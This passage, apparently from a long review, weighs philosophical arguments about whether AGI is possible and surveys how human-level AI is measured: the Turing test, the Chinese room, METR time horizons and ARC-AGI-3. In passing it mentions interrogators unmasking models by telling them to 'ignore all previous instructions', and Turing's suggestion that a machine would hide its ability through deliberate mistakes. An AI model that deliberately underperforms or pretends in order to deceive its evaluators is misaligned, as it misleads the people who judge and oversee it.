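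This leaves open whether learning human behaviour is tractable. Guerzhoy says he hasn't proved that it is, and he agrees with van Rooij and colleagues that nobody has proved AGI to be inevitable. Van Rooij and colleagues argue that anyone who calls it inevitable must first prove that a tractable procedure exists. That is fair if "inevitable" means certain, but people can reasonably consider something likely without such a proof. For example, teachers have no proof that learning to read is tractable, but they expect most of next year's pupils to learn.

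### Landgrebe and Smith on complex systems

Landgrebe and Smith say that their argument has nothing to do with the speed of computers. They first made it in their book *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* (2022), and they defended it against critics in October 2026. In outline, it is:

1. Human intelligence comes from a complex system, which is a person living in natural and social surroundings.
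2. Mathematics can model complex systems only partially, approximately and for limited purposes.
3. A computer can reproduce a system's behaviour only by running an adequate mathematical model of it, whether people write the model or training produces it.
4. Therefore no computer can have human-level intelligence.

They use "complex system" as a technical term for a system in which energy flows in and out, the parts affect one another in ways that depend on the context, and the range of possible states itself changes. They contrast this with a "logic system", whose behaviour people can capture in explicit equations. A nuclear reactor is a logic system while it runs normally, but becomes a complex system if it gets out of control. Conversation is one of their main examples of a complex system. What counts as a good reply depends on what both people have said and what they want, so it changes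 with each remark.

The formal part of the argument concerns ergodicity. A process is ergodic if following one case for a long time gives the same average as looking at many cases at once. If *X*₁, *X*₂ and so on are successive measurements of some quantity in one case, this means that as their number *m* grows,

$$\frac{X_1+X_2+\cdots+X_m}{m}\ \longrightarrow\ E[X]$$

The left side is the average over a single history, and the right side is the average over all possible histories. Rolling a die is ergodic. One person who rolls it six thousand times will average about 3.5, and so will six thousand people who roll once each.

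If half the coins in a bag have two heads and the other half have two tails, and you draw one and keep tossing it, you will see only heads or only tails. Among everyone who does this, though, about half of all tosses come up heads. This process isn't ergodic, so you would be badly wrong if you tried to learn about everyone's coins from your own tosses.

Landgrebe and Smith's own example is a gamble that they take from Ole Peters. In each round, a player's money is equally likely to grow by a factor of 1.5 or to shrink by a factor of 0.6. The average factor is

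$$\tfrac12(1.5)+\tfrac12(0.6)=1.05$$

so the players' average wealth grows by 5% per round. But someone who wins as often as she loses has her money multiplied by 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9 every two rounds. Her typical factor per round is

$$\sqrt{1.5\times0.6}\approx0.949$$

which is a loss of about 5%.

Someone who starts with $100 will have $225, $90, $90 or $36 after two rounds, with equal probability. The average is $110.25, but three players out of four have lost money. After a hundred rounds, the average is over $13,000, while the typical player has about 52 cents and only about one in seven is ahead. The average is high because a few players have become very rich, so it is a very misleading guide to what will happen to any one player.

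### From the gamble to machine learning

Training also relies on an average. It makes the average error on past examples small, in the hope that this will also be true of the expected error on new cases,

$$R(f)=E_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\big[\ell(f(x),y)\big]$$

where *f* is the network and *ℓ* measures how wrong its answer is. This works if the new cases come from the same distribution 𝒟 as the training examples. A program that learned from the records of 2019 how many commuters take the 8 a.m. train would have been wildly wrong in April 2020. Landgrebe and Smith argue that human life is always like this, because both people and their surroundings are complex and non-ergodic. However well a machine does in training, they say, it has no guarantee of doing well afterwards.

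But the gamble can be modelled mathematically and learned. Its rule is simple and never changes. From the records of a few hundred rounds, a program could learn that money grows by half or shrinks by 40% about equally often, and work out what happens to a typical player. It could even find a way to win. If you stake only a quarter of your money each round, a win multiplies your wealth by 1.125 and a loss by 0.9. One win and one loss together multiply it by 1.0125, so you typically gain about 0.6% per round. Landgrebe and Smith themselves say that the example doesn't generalise to real complex systems. So besides showing that human life is non-ergodic, they have to show that it contains too few lasting patterns for a machine to learn from.

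Learning from a limited past would be a problem for people too. Hardly any teachers had lived through a pandemic lockdown before 2020, but many moved their lessons online within weeks. They could do this because most of what they knew about children, arithmetic and computers was still true. They managed without a guarantee that their experience would be useful, and a machine may be able to as well.

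Landgrebe and Smith agree that the brain can respond adequately to non-ergodic processes "without any preparation", and they call this ability intelligence. But a person in a new situation has had years of preparation in other situations, as well as whatever evolution built in. More importantly, Landgrebe and Smith are materialists, so in their view the brain is a physical system, and it copes with a complex world without having an exact model of it.

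The philosopher Jonathan Simon turns this into a dilemma in *Is Intelligence Non-Computational Dynamical Coupling?* If coping means doing as well as someone with accurate models of the world would, people don't cope. If it means less than that, a computer might cope without such models too. Landgrebe and Smith accepted that the argument Simon criticised was flawed, but said it wasn't theirs. In their view, humans can apply their intelligence to any subject, and obviously a complex system can have this ability and a computer can't. But whether a computer could have it is the question in dispute.

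Landgrebe and Smith seem to use "model" in two senses. Every program is mathematical in that it follows exact rules for turning inputs into outputs, but those rules needn't predict the system the program deals with. A thermostat keeps a room at 20 degrees by turning the heating on when it gets colder than that, even though nobody can predict the room's turbulent air currents in detail. Intelligence requires much better rules than a thermostat's, but Landgrebe and Smith can't establish that no program can have them just by showing that nobody can predict people or their surroundings.

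### Whether a network could represent intelligence

Supporters of neural networks sometimes appeal to a theorem from 1989. Suppose that *f* is a continuous function on a closed and bounded set of inputs. For any error *ε* greater than zero, however small, some network with a single hidden layer,

$$g(x)=C\,\sigma(Ax+b)$$

differs from *f* by less than *ε* everywhere on that set. Here *A*, *b* and *C* contain the network's adjustable numbers, and *σ* is the rule that turns each unit's total into a signal. If intelligent behaviour is a function from inputs to outputs, then some network can come as close to it as anyone likes.

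Landgrebe and Smith rightly answer that the existence of such a network doesn't mean that training will find it. They also object that the theorem requires a fixed function, whereas the right response to the same words changes with context. For example, "I'm fine" means something different after a quarrel than after a holiday. But a fixed function can respond differently in the two cases if its input includes the earlier conversation. Language models take in the conversation so far, up to a maximum length. A changing context therefore doesn't by itself show that they can't learn the right function, though this doesn't prove that they can.

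### Rapaport's review and the authors' answers

Landgrebe and Smith say that mathematics cannot model complex systems. Rapaport (2024), in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?*, points out that this could mean either that no known method can model them or that no method ever could. Their book claims the second, and compares it with Turing's result that no program can tell, for every program, whether it will eventually stop. But Turing proved that such a program would lead to a contradiction, and Rapaport finds no proof of this kind in the book, only a long survey of existing methods that fall short.

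The book accepts that mathematicians will discover new types of model. But it says that modelling complex systems would take a bigger revolution than the invention of calculus, and that leading scientists, including Richard Feynman and Werner Heisenberg, have ruled this out. Rapaport replies that this is just an appeal to authority. Before Newton and Leibniz invented calculus, people might have thought it equally impossible to understand motion as well as we do now.

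Rapaport also questions whether a machine needs a nearly complete model. The book's standard for self-driving cars is a reliability that only mathematical proof can provide, which human drivers don't meet. A hot-air balloonist doesn't need to know where each atom of gas is, and would find the information distracting. Human intelligence also varies a lot from person to person, so a machine only has to fall within that range. Rapaport compares the book's argument to saying that people can reach the moon only by ladder, and that no ladder is long enough.

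Landgrebe and Smith replied that they had never demanded perfection. In their view, people have no idea how to reproduce intelligence at any level of accuracy, not even that of a parrot that is looking for food and masters a new situation without trial and error. They said that mathematics describes regularities and that complex systems are irregular. When Rapaport asked what turbulence has to do with thinking, they pointed out that blood flows turbulently through the vessels that supply the brain.

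This answer avoids Rapaport's objection about perfection, but it makes their claim much easier to refute, because even a rough imitation of intelligence now counts against it. They accept that some partial models work, such as language models, which they say get syntax mostly right. But those models have achieved much more than that. According to Rapaport, the book describes mastery of language as both necessary and sufficient for AGI. It also says that people couldn't even begin to collect enough data to train a network to respond appropriately throughout any conversation. Two years later, Smith counted producing and interpreting language among the few human abilities that machines had matched. He may mean less than mastery, but the book gave no reason to expect even that.

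In their article of October 2026, Landgrebe and Smith make a more specific prediction. They expect harder tests to show that machines can't cope with "token sequences that are absent from their training material", meaning text unlike anything they have seen. They put little weight on high scores in standard tests, partly because models may have seen the answers in training. Six weeks after the article, Levent Alpöge used Anthropic's models to prove the generalised Riemann hypothesis, as Aaronson (2026) describes in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*. Bernhard Riemann proposed the original hypothesis in 1859. The new proof includes 17.4 million lines for the proof checker Lean. The models can't have seen this proof in training, because nobody had found one before.

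The proof refutes Landgrebe and Smith's prediction as worded, but they could reply that mathematics is a logic system, whose rules never change. A better test of their view would be a job whose conditions keep changing, such as running a small restaurant through a change of suppliers, a bad review and a flooded kitchen. If machines kept failing at such jobs while people with no more relevant experience succeeded, we would have reason to think that the machines lacked something important. But a better learning method could overturn that experimental finding, whereas Landgrebe and Smith claim to have shown that no such method can exist.

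## Whether human-like behaviour is enough

Suppose a machine could run that restaurant well and do everything else that people do. Some philosophers would still deny that it was intelligent or understood anything, while others think it would be unreasonable to require more. The possibility claim could be true on either view, but people who agree about what today's machines can do may still disagree about whether to call them intelligent.

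### The imitation game

In 1950 Turing wanted to avoid an argument about the word "think". If its meaning depended only on how people use it, he wrote, an opinion poll could settle whether machines think, which is absurd. He considered the question "too meaningless to deserve discussion" and replaced it with one about a game. An interrogator sends typed questions to a man and a woman in another room and tries to work out which is which. The man tries to mislead the interrogator, and the woman tries to help. Turing asked whether the interrogator would be wrong as often if a machine took the man's place. In the version that became standard, a machine and a person both try to convince the interrogator that they are human.

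Typing hides a player's looks and voice, but the interrogator can still ask about almost anything. In Turing's sample answers, the player refuses to write a sonnet, saying "I never could write poetry", and takes 30 seconds to add 34,957 and 70,764, giving an answer of 105,621, which is 100 too low. Turing later explains that a machine would have to make deliberate mistakes in arithmetic, because its accuracy would otherwise reveal it.

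A machine might also think in such an unfamiliar way that it lost the imitation game. Turing called this a very strong objection, but said it needn't worry anyone if a machine won. He therefore treated winning as enough to show intelligence but not necessary for it. Some critics insisted that a machine must have feelings behind its words. Turing answered that nobody can feel another person's thoughts, so we rely on the "polite convention that everyone thinks".

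### The 2025 test

In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, Jones and Bergen (2025) report a version of the game with 126 psychology students and 158 paid online workers. (This is Benjamin Bergen, not Chen's co-author Leon Bergen.) Each interrogator used a split screen to exchange messages with a person and a machine at the same time for up to five minutes, then chose which one was human. The machines' replies came after a short delay to imitate reading and typing.

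Some models received only the rules, recent news and an instruction to convince the interrogator that they were human. Others also received a character to play: a shy 19-year-old who likes video games, uses slang, rarely writes more than a few words and doesn't pretend to know much. For comparison, the researchers included the older model GPT-4o and ELIZA, a 1960s chatbot that follows simple rules. The table gives the percentage of games in which the interrogator took the machine for the human. Random guessing would give 50%.

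| Machine | Students | Online workers | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with a character | 69 | 76 | 73 |
| LLaMa-3.1 with a character | 45 | 65 | 56 |
| LLaMa-3.1, basic instruction | 26 | 47 | 38 |
| GPT-4.5, basic instruction | 28 | 42 | 36 |
| ELIZA | 18 | 27 | 23 |
| GPT-4o, basic instruction | 17 | 25 | 21 |

ELIZA's low score shows that the interrogators weren't guessing. They could usually tell a person from a weak program, but they chose GPT-4.5 over the real person nearly three times out of four. People had still been ahead a year earlier, in *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2024), where interrogators talked to one partner at a time and judged real people to be human 67% of the time and GPT-4 54%.

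But the 2025 conversations were short, typically eight messages, and mostly undemanding. Interrogators made small talk in 61% of games and tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12%. They did best when they said something bizarre or told the other player to ignore all previous instructions, but few tried either. They were not experts, and the researchers offered them no reward for correct answers.

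GPT-4.5 also needed to play a character to win. Jones and Bergen think this hardly matters, since developers could train a model to behave that way all the time. That is reasonable, because an instruction to play a shy teenager only helps a machine that can do it. The bigger problem is that the character helped partly by hiding what the model knew, since not knowing something was one of the best clues that a player was human. Jones and Bergen conclude that the game tests how human a machine seems rather than how intelligent it is.

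Longer imitation games with expert interrogators would be better evidence of intelligence. Searle and the philosopher Ned Block argued that even perfect answers would not be enough.

### The Chinese room

Searle (1980), in *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, discusses a program from Roger Schank's group at Yale that answered questions about stories. In one story, a man orders a hamburger, it arrives burned to a crisp, and he storms out without paying. The story doesn't say whether he ate the hamburger, but the program could answer that he didn't, because Schank's group had given it information about what usually happens in restaurants. Some researchers claimed that such programs literally understood the stories.

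Searle, who knows no Chinese, imagines that he is locked in a room with a rulebook in English. People outside pass him stories and questions in Chinese. The rules tell him which Chinese symbols to hand back, and he identifies every symbol purely by its shape. The rules are so good that his answers are indistinguishable from a native speaker's, yet he doesn't understand a word. His argument is:

1. Running a program means handling symbols by exact rules, without using their meanings.
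2. A person could run any program, even one that gives perfect answers in Chinese, without understanding Chinese.
3. Therefore running a program is not enough to produce understanding.
4. Brains do produce understanding.
5. Therefore brains don't produce it just by running a program, and any machine that understands must have the brain's power to cause understanding.

In Searle's view, people are machines that think, and an artificial machine could think too if engineers reproduced the right causes, perhaps with a different chemistry. He rejects only the idea that the right program is enough, whatever it runs on. McCarthy's report that Searle considers intelligent non-biological machines incoherent therefore goes further than Searle does here. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument*, Searle's wider target is functionalism, the view that what matters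 for a mental state is its role in causing other states and behaviour, not the material that fills that role.

The most natural objection, the systems reply, is that the man is only one part of a system that also includes the rulebook, the paper and the stored symbols, and that the whole system understands Chinese. Searle answers that the man could memorise the rules and do all the work in his head. The whole system would then be inside him, and he still wouldn't understand Chinese. Searle also rejects the suggestion that the man would contain two systems, one for each language, that both understand. The English one connects "hamburger" with hamburgers, while the Chinese one only connects squiggles with other squiggles. He adds that if processing information were enough for understanding, we would have to say that stomachs understand things.

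The man doesn't understand Chinese, but it doesn't follow that nothing in him does. Suppose a poor chess player memorised a chess program and worked through its calculations in his head. He would make brilliant moves without seeing why they were good, so an ability can belong to the procedure rather than the person carrying it out. Searle could say that understanding is different from ability, but he would then need more evidence than what the man in the room notices. The story also makes the rules sound manageable. Producing one word with a 100-billion-weight network takes roughly one multiplication per weight, which would take a person over 3,000 years at one multiplication a second. We have little reason to trust our intuitions about what such a large process would lack.

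Searle's deeper reason is that symbols in a computer mean something only to the people who write the program or read its answers. The robot reply is that the symbols would gain meaning if the computer were put in a robot with a camera and arms, which would connect them to real hamburgers. Searle responds by imagining himself in the computer's place. Some of the Chinese symbols now come from the camera, and some that he hands back move the robot's legs, but he doesn't know this and understands no more than before. He adds that anyone who makes this reply has accepted that handling symbols isn't enough by itself. He is right, but engineers lose little by accepting this, since they can build robots as well as programs.

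Searle says much the same about a program that simulates every neuron of a Chinese speaker. He argues that a man could run the simulation by opening and closing valves in a huge network of water pipes, and that neither the man nor the pipes would understand Chinese. On this view, even a perfect whole brain emulation might not understand anything.

Searle accepts that a computer could behave as though it understood, but denies that it would understand. His argument therefore gives no reason to expect machines to fail at any task, and no success at a task could refute it. Anyone who expects machines to fail because they lack understanding needs another argument, since the man in Searle's Chinese room answers perfectly without understanding Chinese.

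### The lookup table

The rules in Searle's room could be extremely sophisticated, but *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (Block, 1981) describes a machine that is almost as simple as possible. Programmers list every possible hour-long typed conversation between two people in which the second person's replies all make sense. Block suggests that they might base those replies on what his Aunt Bertha would say. When the judge types a sentence, the machine finds a conversation that begins with it and prints the next line. After the judge's second sentence, the machine looks for a conversation that begins with all three lines so far, and so on.

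Such a machine could answer sensibly whatever the judge typed, but Block says it has "the intelligence of a toaster". If it makes a clever pun, a programmer thought of that pun. Block compares the machine to a man who plays two chess grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves against the other. The man's play looks brilliant, but it isn't evidence that he is good at chess.

Block concludes that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on what produces it. He rules out only some ways of producing the right answers, such as looking them all up, and doesn't require a machine to think as we do. If we had made friends with Martians and then discovered that their minds worked very differently from ours, he says, it would be crude chauvinism to decide that they weren't intelligent.

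The table would be absurdly large. Suppose a conversation contains 2,000 typed characters, which is about a page, and there are 30 symbols to choose from. There are 30 possibilities for the first character, 900 for the first two and 27,000 for the first three. For all 2,000, the number is

$$30^{2000}=10^{2000\times\log_{10}30}\approx10^{2954}$$

The table doesn't have to contain every possible conversation, because it needs only one reply to each thing the judge might type. If the judge types half of the characters, that leaves 30¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 10¹⁴⁷⁷, possibilities, whereas the observable universe has only about 10⁸⁰ atoms. Block considers an estimate that excludes meaningless sentences and still comes to 10¹⁵⁰⁰ hour-long conversations.

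Block considers the size irrelevant because he is attacking a definition. If intelligence is the capacity to give sensible replies, then anything with that capacity must be intelligent, including a machine we can only imagine. One imaginable machine that has the capacity but isn't intelligent is therefore enough to refute the definition.

The table's size matters a great deal to people who treat behaviour as evidence of intelligence rather than its definition. *There Can Be No Turing-Test-Passing Memorizing Machines* (Shieber, 2014) calculates how long a test such a machine could pass within physical limits. If no table for a long conversation can exist, a machine that does well in a long conversation must be producing its answers another way. A language model with a trillion weights can't contain 10¹⁴⁷⁷ separate replies. It may have memorised many sentences, but it must also have more general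 ways of producing answers.

Block replies that anyone who adds that an intelligent machine must work without a gigantic table has accepted that its inner workings matter. He is right, but this barely weakens the case for behavioural tests. Their defenders can agree that intelligence requires the right kind of inner process and still say, as Shieber does, that a Turing test can reveal whether a machine meets such conditions.

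Block also imagines a computer that predicts your behaviour by calculating the path of every particle in your body. Unlike the table, it wouldn't have to grow to handle a longer conversation, since it would keep solving the same equations. He thinks it wouldn't be intelligent either. This is much less obvious than it is for the table, because the computer would reproduce everything your brain does when you solve a problem. The table shows that sensible behaviour doesn't guarantee intelligence, but it gives us little reason to doubt the intelligence of a machine that could really exist.

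### The dispute over language models

Chen and colleagues relied on behaviour when they argued in *Nature* in February 2026 that language models already have general intelligence. Their reasoning, quoted in Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, is that we infer other people's intelligence from what they say and the problems they solve, without looking inside their heads, and should treat machines the same way. They accept that no single test is decisive, but say that evidence accumulates across three levels, from ordinary conversation through expert work in several fields to revolutionary discoveries. Johnson reports their view that the best models had reached the first two levels, and that few humans reach the third.

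The philosopher Tim Maudlin replied on Daily Nous that, besides how other people behave, we also know that they are human and usually that they aren't secretly using a phone. He compared this to recognising fruit, where a quick look is enough in a normal grocery shop, but not if you know that people have been filling the shelves with convincing fakes.

Probability makes his point precise. Let *I* mean that someone has the ability in question, *B* the behaviour we see, and *O* what we know about its origin. Then

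$$\frac{P(I\mid B,O)}{P(\neg I\mid B,O)}=\frac{P(B\mid I,O)}{P(B\mid\neg I,O)}\times\frac{P(I\mid O)}{P(\neg I\mid O)}$$

Suppose a student hands in an excellent translation from Spanish. Of students who know Spanish well, 90% would manage this. Perhaps 1% of the others would manage it without a phone, so if no one had a phone, the translation would multiply the odds that she knows Spanish well by 90. If everyone had a phone, 90% of the others would manage it too, and the translation would not change the odds.

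Maudlin is right that the origin of behaviour is relevant evidence, but how much it weakens the case that a machine is intelligent depends on how likely the same behaviour would be without intelligence. A correct answer to an exam question is weak evidence if the answer was in the training data. A new proof, like the one of the generalised Riemann hypothesis that Levent Alpöge produced with Anthropic's models in November 2026, is much stronger evidence, because there was no earlier proof to copy.

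Maudlin goes further and says that behaviour alone could never be enough. He thinks that calling something intelligent means saying it does something suitably similar to what we do when we think. He considers the impossible size of Block's table irrelevant, and says language models prove that a much smaller unintelligent system can give mostly good answers. But this assumes that language models are unintelligent, which is what he needs to show. He also admits that nobody understands how we think, which makes it hard to say what is similar enough. If inner workings count, evidence about them can also support the view that machines are intelligent. A contributor to Leiter Reports' *Do LLMs already have human-level intelligence?* cites research suggesting that language models plan parts of their answers in advance.

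In *AI and the human mind*, a reply in *Nature*, Vannacci (2026) objects that Chen and colleagues treat people and language models as comparable black boxes. Nobody fully understands what generates human thought, but engineers designed language models and know that the models work by predicting text. Vannacci argues that this mechanism is enough to explain the models' behaviour, so we don't need to suppose that they are intelligent. He accepts that AGI may be possible, but would want evidence that a system's known mechanism can't fully account for what it does.

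Probably no computer could meet this standard. McCarthy's ideal machine would fail because its designers understood everything it did. If neuroscientists ever fully explained the brain, the same reasoning would suggest that people weren't intelligent either. Besides, "predicting text" describes the task the network was trained to do and doesn't explain how the network does it, just as saying that a student was trying to pass an exam doesn't explain how she solved an equation.

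Other critics argue that the models' behaviour isn't good enough. The legal philosopher Brian Leiter says that language models decide cases more like law students than like judges. Judges often have political or practical reasons that they leave out of their written opinions, so he thinks a model that learns from those opinions has no access to the unstated reasons. But lawyers learn to guess such reasons from the pattern of a judge's decisions, and a model could do this too. The difference Leiter describes is one of behaviour, so researchers can test whether it persists.

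One of the objections Chen and colleagues answer is that intelligence needs a body. They reply that we would call an alien intelligent even if it spoke to us only by radio, and that Stephen Hawking was no less intelligent for communicating almost entirely through text and synthesised speech. Critics on Daily Nous point out that Hawking did have a body and a life in the world. They add that Chen and colleagues first define general intelligence as the ability to do almost all the cognitive tasks humans can do, but then call it human-centred bias to count tasks that involve movement. *Turing cycles* (2026) criticises a similar shift from "general intelligence" to "artificial general intelligence". The alien example shows that something can be intelligent without doing everything humans do, but a machine needs to do nearly all of it to be at human level.

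They accept that language models don't set their own goals as people do, and that even coding agents usually wait for someone to give them a task. They compare the models to the Oracle of Delphi, which answered only when someone asked. A critic on Leiter Reports replies that people believed the oracle had purposes of its own, and that in a new situation an intelligent being must work out what is worth doing. Many jobs require this. Someone whose only instruction is to keep a shop going must decide whether to fix the roof or find a new supplier first. But her employer chose the overall goal, and nobody thinks she is less intelligent for that. A machine would need the same ability to choose intermediate goals, whether or not it set its own overall goals.

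The last objection is that children learn from far less data than language models do. Chen and colleagues answer that a chess master who took ten years to reach that level plays just as well as one who took a single year. The philosopher Elisa Freschi responds that the gap between a baby and a language model is far too large for this comparison, and suggests that the baby recognises patterns while the model depends on sheer quantity. The chess example is a good defence of the skills a model already has, but it doesn't address the ability to learn, which people also have. A new employee who can learn an unfamiliar job from a few weeks of experience is more able than one who would need ten thousand years of it.

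## How a claim of human-level intelligence is tested

To test whether a machine has reached human level, researchers have to choose the tasks, the people to compare it with, and the result that counts as passing. They have made these choices very differently, so a machine can pass by one standard and fail by another.

### A formula for intelligence

*Universal Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) gives the most general standard, which doesn't mention people. It defines intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. An environment is anything that responds to the agent's actions with observations and rewards. In one example, a player guesses how many of two tossed coins will land heads, and keeps the coins if the guess is right. With fair coins, the best strategy is always to guess one. If the coins are biased, an intelligent player will eventually notice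 and guess differently.

The score of an agent *π* is

$$\Upsilon(\pi)=\sum_{\mu\in E}2^{-K(\mu)}\,V_\mu^\pi$$

Here *V* is the total reward the agent can expect in environment *μ*, on a scale from 0 to 1, and *E* contains every environment a computer could simulate. *K*(*μ*) is the environment's complexity, defined as the length in binary digits of the shortest program that describes it. Each extra digit halves an environment's weight, so simple environments matter most.

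Suppose there were only two environments. One is a game that rewards the player for doing something different from last time, with a complexity of 3. The other is chess, with a complexity of 10, though the real figure would be much higher. Their weights are 1/8 and 1/1,024. A program that plays perfect chess and can do nothing else scores

$$\tfrac18\times0+\tfrac1{1024}\times1\approx0.001$$

A simple learner that earns 80% of the reward in the first game and loses every game of chess scores 0.1, about a hundred times as much. Legg and Hutter welcome results like this. By their measure, Deep Blue has very little intelligence because it can only play chess.

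They justify the weights by Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits. If an intelligence test asks what comes after 2, 4, 6, 8, the expected answer is 10. A more complicated formula fits the same four numbers and gives 58 as the next number, but intelligent people choose the simple rule. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) rejects this justification. The choice of weights matters because many environments people care about, such as a school or a hospital, are extremely complicated and would hardly affect the score.

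Nobody can calculate the score exactly, because nobody can calculate *K*, the length of the shortest program that describes an environment. A short program may exist even when the data look random, as with the first million digits of π. Finding a program that describes the environment shows only that *K* is no greater than that program's length. To rule out a shorter one, you would have to run every shorter program, and some might never stop. Turing proved that no general method can identify those. Researchers can approximate the score, but they would have to test people in the same way to find out what counts as human level.

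### Comparing machines with people

In 2023 Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed a scale called Levels of AGI, which separates how well a system performs from how broad its abilities are. *Towards Building Specialized Generalist AI with System 1 and System 2 Fusion* (2024) sets out the levels of performance:

| Level | Compared with people |
|---|---|
| 0: No AI | No comparison |
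| 1: Emerging | As good as an unskilled person, or somewhat better |
| 2: Competent | At least as good as the median skilled adult |
| 3: Expert | In the top 10% of skilled adults |
| 4: Virtuoso | In the top 1% of skilled adults |
| 5: Superhuman | Better than everyone |

Each level can apply to a narrow system or a general one. Deep Blue and AlphaGo are narrow systems at the virtuoso level. Early chatbots were general systems, but only at the emerging level.

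The scale distinguishes being good at something from being good at many things, but nobody can simply apply it to a new model. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) points out that Morris and colleagues listed requirements for future tests but didn't supply the tests. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) reports that Atoosa Kasirzadeh and Iason Gabriel object to having only two categories of breadth. A system that could do most office work but couldn't learn a new language would be far from narrow but not quite general. They propose five levels instead.

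In March 2026, Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, also at Google DeepMind, proposed a more detailed comparison in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*. They divide intelligence into ten faculties, including perception, attention, learning, reasoning and social cognition. A representative sample of adults who have finished secondary school would take the same tests as the machine, under the same conditions, and the machine would get a percentile for each faculty. But several faculties, including attention, learning and social cognition, still lack good tests.

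One result they consider significant is beating the median person in all ten faculties. If the faculties were unrelated, only one person in 1,024 (2¹⁰) would be above the median in all of them. Because they are related, more people than that would succeed, but still fewer than half. A machine could therefore be as capable as many people and fail this test.

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) compares machines with a well-educated adult. It divides intelligence into ten abilities, using a theory that psychologists developed from a century of human ability tests. Each ability is worth 10% of the total score, and a machine that scores 100% counts as AGI.

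| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving knowledge accurately | 4 | 4 |
| Vision | 0 | 4 |
| Hearing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** |

The individual scores are more informative than the total. A machine that was perfect at everything except storing memories would score 90%, but it wouldn't remember its colleagues from one day to the next. The definition also leaves out physical skills and the specialised knowledge that most jobs require. In August 2026 Hendrycks and colleagues' website still gave scores only for GPT-4 and GPT-5, so the 57% is badly out of date.

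### Measuring tasks by how long people take

METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI models, measures the difficulty of a task by the time a skilled person needs for it. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. Professionals with about five years' experience on average do most of the tasks, which come mainly from software, machine learning and computer security. METR then runs each model on the same tasks and fits a curve, roughly

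$$P(t)=\frac{1}{1+(t/h)^{\beta}}$$

where *P* is the model's chance of success on a task that takes a person time *t*, and *β* is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The model's time horizon is *h*, the length at which it succeeds half the time.

A model with a long horizon can still be unreliable. *GPT-6能力显著提升但业界仍未就AGI达成共识* (2026), from the Chinese technology site Huxiu, reports a horizon that falls from 12 hours to 70 minutes when the required success rate rises from 50% to 80%. This corresponds to a *β* of about 0.6. On the same curve, the model would still fail about one in twenty tasks that take a person five minutes, which would be a poor record for a competent employee.

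The horizon is based on how long tasks take people, though it is often mistaken for the length of time a model can work alone. Models usually finish much faster than people do. The human times are for someone new to the project, like a freelancer on the first day, and people who know the project well would be quicker. METR's tasks come with clear instructions and answers that a computer can check. In METR's experiments, models did worse on messier tasks, and much worse when people judged the work as a whole.

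By early 2026 the best models were nearly too capable for the test to measure. It had 228 tasks, but only 31 took a person eight hours or more (METR, 2026). Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, reports a result of about 12 hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. METR has since added harder tasks. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, found that public models were still improving fast but becoming harder to measure.

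METR also tested models on some tasks that depend on judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Most people couldn't design a useful AI evaluation either, so the first failure is weak evidence about whether models match an ordinary person. It is more relevant to the claim that models can replace researchers.

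### Learning unfamiliar games

The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs a series of tests called ARC-AGI, defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. Tests of skills a system already has don't measure how efficiently it learns new ones.

The latest version, ARC-AGI-3, consists of simple games without instructions. The player has to experiment, work out the rules and the goal, and plan how to win. About 500 members of the public tried the games, and people can solve all of them. For each level, the human standard is the median number of actions taken by those who finished it. Every leading model scored below 1% when the test came out in 2026, according to *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark* (Buntz, 2026).

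About six months later, on 3 September, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra and announced a score of 99.9%. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports both that score and one of 62.7%. The same model got both scores, but the software around it, called a harness, was different.

In the standard harness, the model can write notes and keep them throughout a game. But its private reasoning disappears after each action, according to The Decoder. The other harness, the Provider Adapter, uses OpenAI's features to preserve the reasoning between moves and condense the older parts of a long session.

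| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

With the adapter and maximum effort, Astra used fewer actions than the human standard on 96% of levels. Testing Astra with the adapter seems the fairer comparison with people, because people remember their reasoning from one move to the next. Anyone who can use the system can also use its memory, and Burnell and colleagues recommend testing whole systems, including their built-in tools.

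The standard harness is better for comparing models. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* notes that many reports, including its own, compared Astra's 99.9% with 7.8% for OpenAI's previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. But Sol's score came from the standard harness, so the proper comparison was with Astra's 62.7% on that harness, which is still a large improvement. Other models also gain from better software. Nvidia built a harness that took Claude Opus 5 from 30.2% to clearing every level.

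By the foundation's measure, Astra learned these games at least as efficiently as people do, but the foundation said it was not claiming that Astra was AGI. The games have fixed rules and definite goals, and learning them is a small part of learning "any skill a human can". The computer scientist Toby Walsh told ACS, Australia's professional body for computing, that the "general" in AGI probably means there will never be a single test for it.

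### The claims of September 2026

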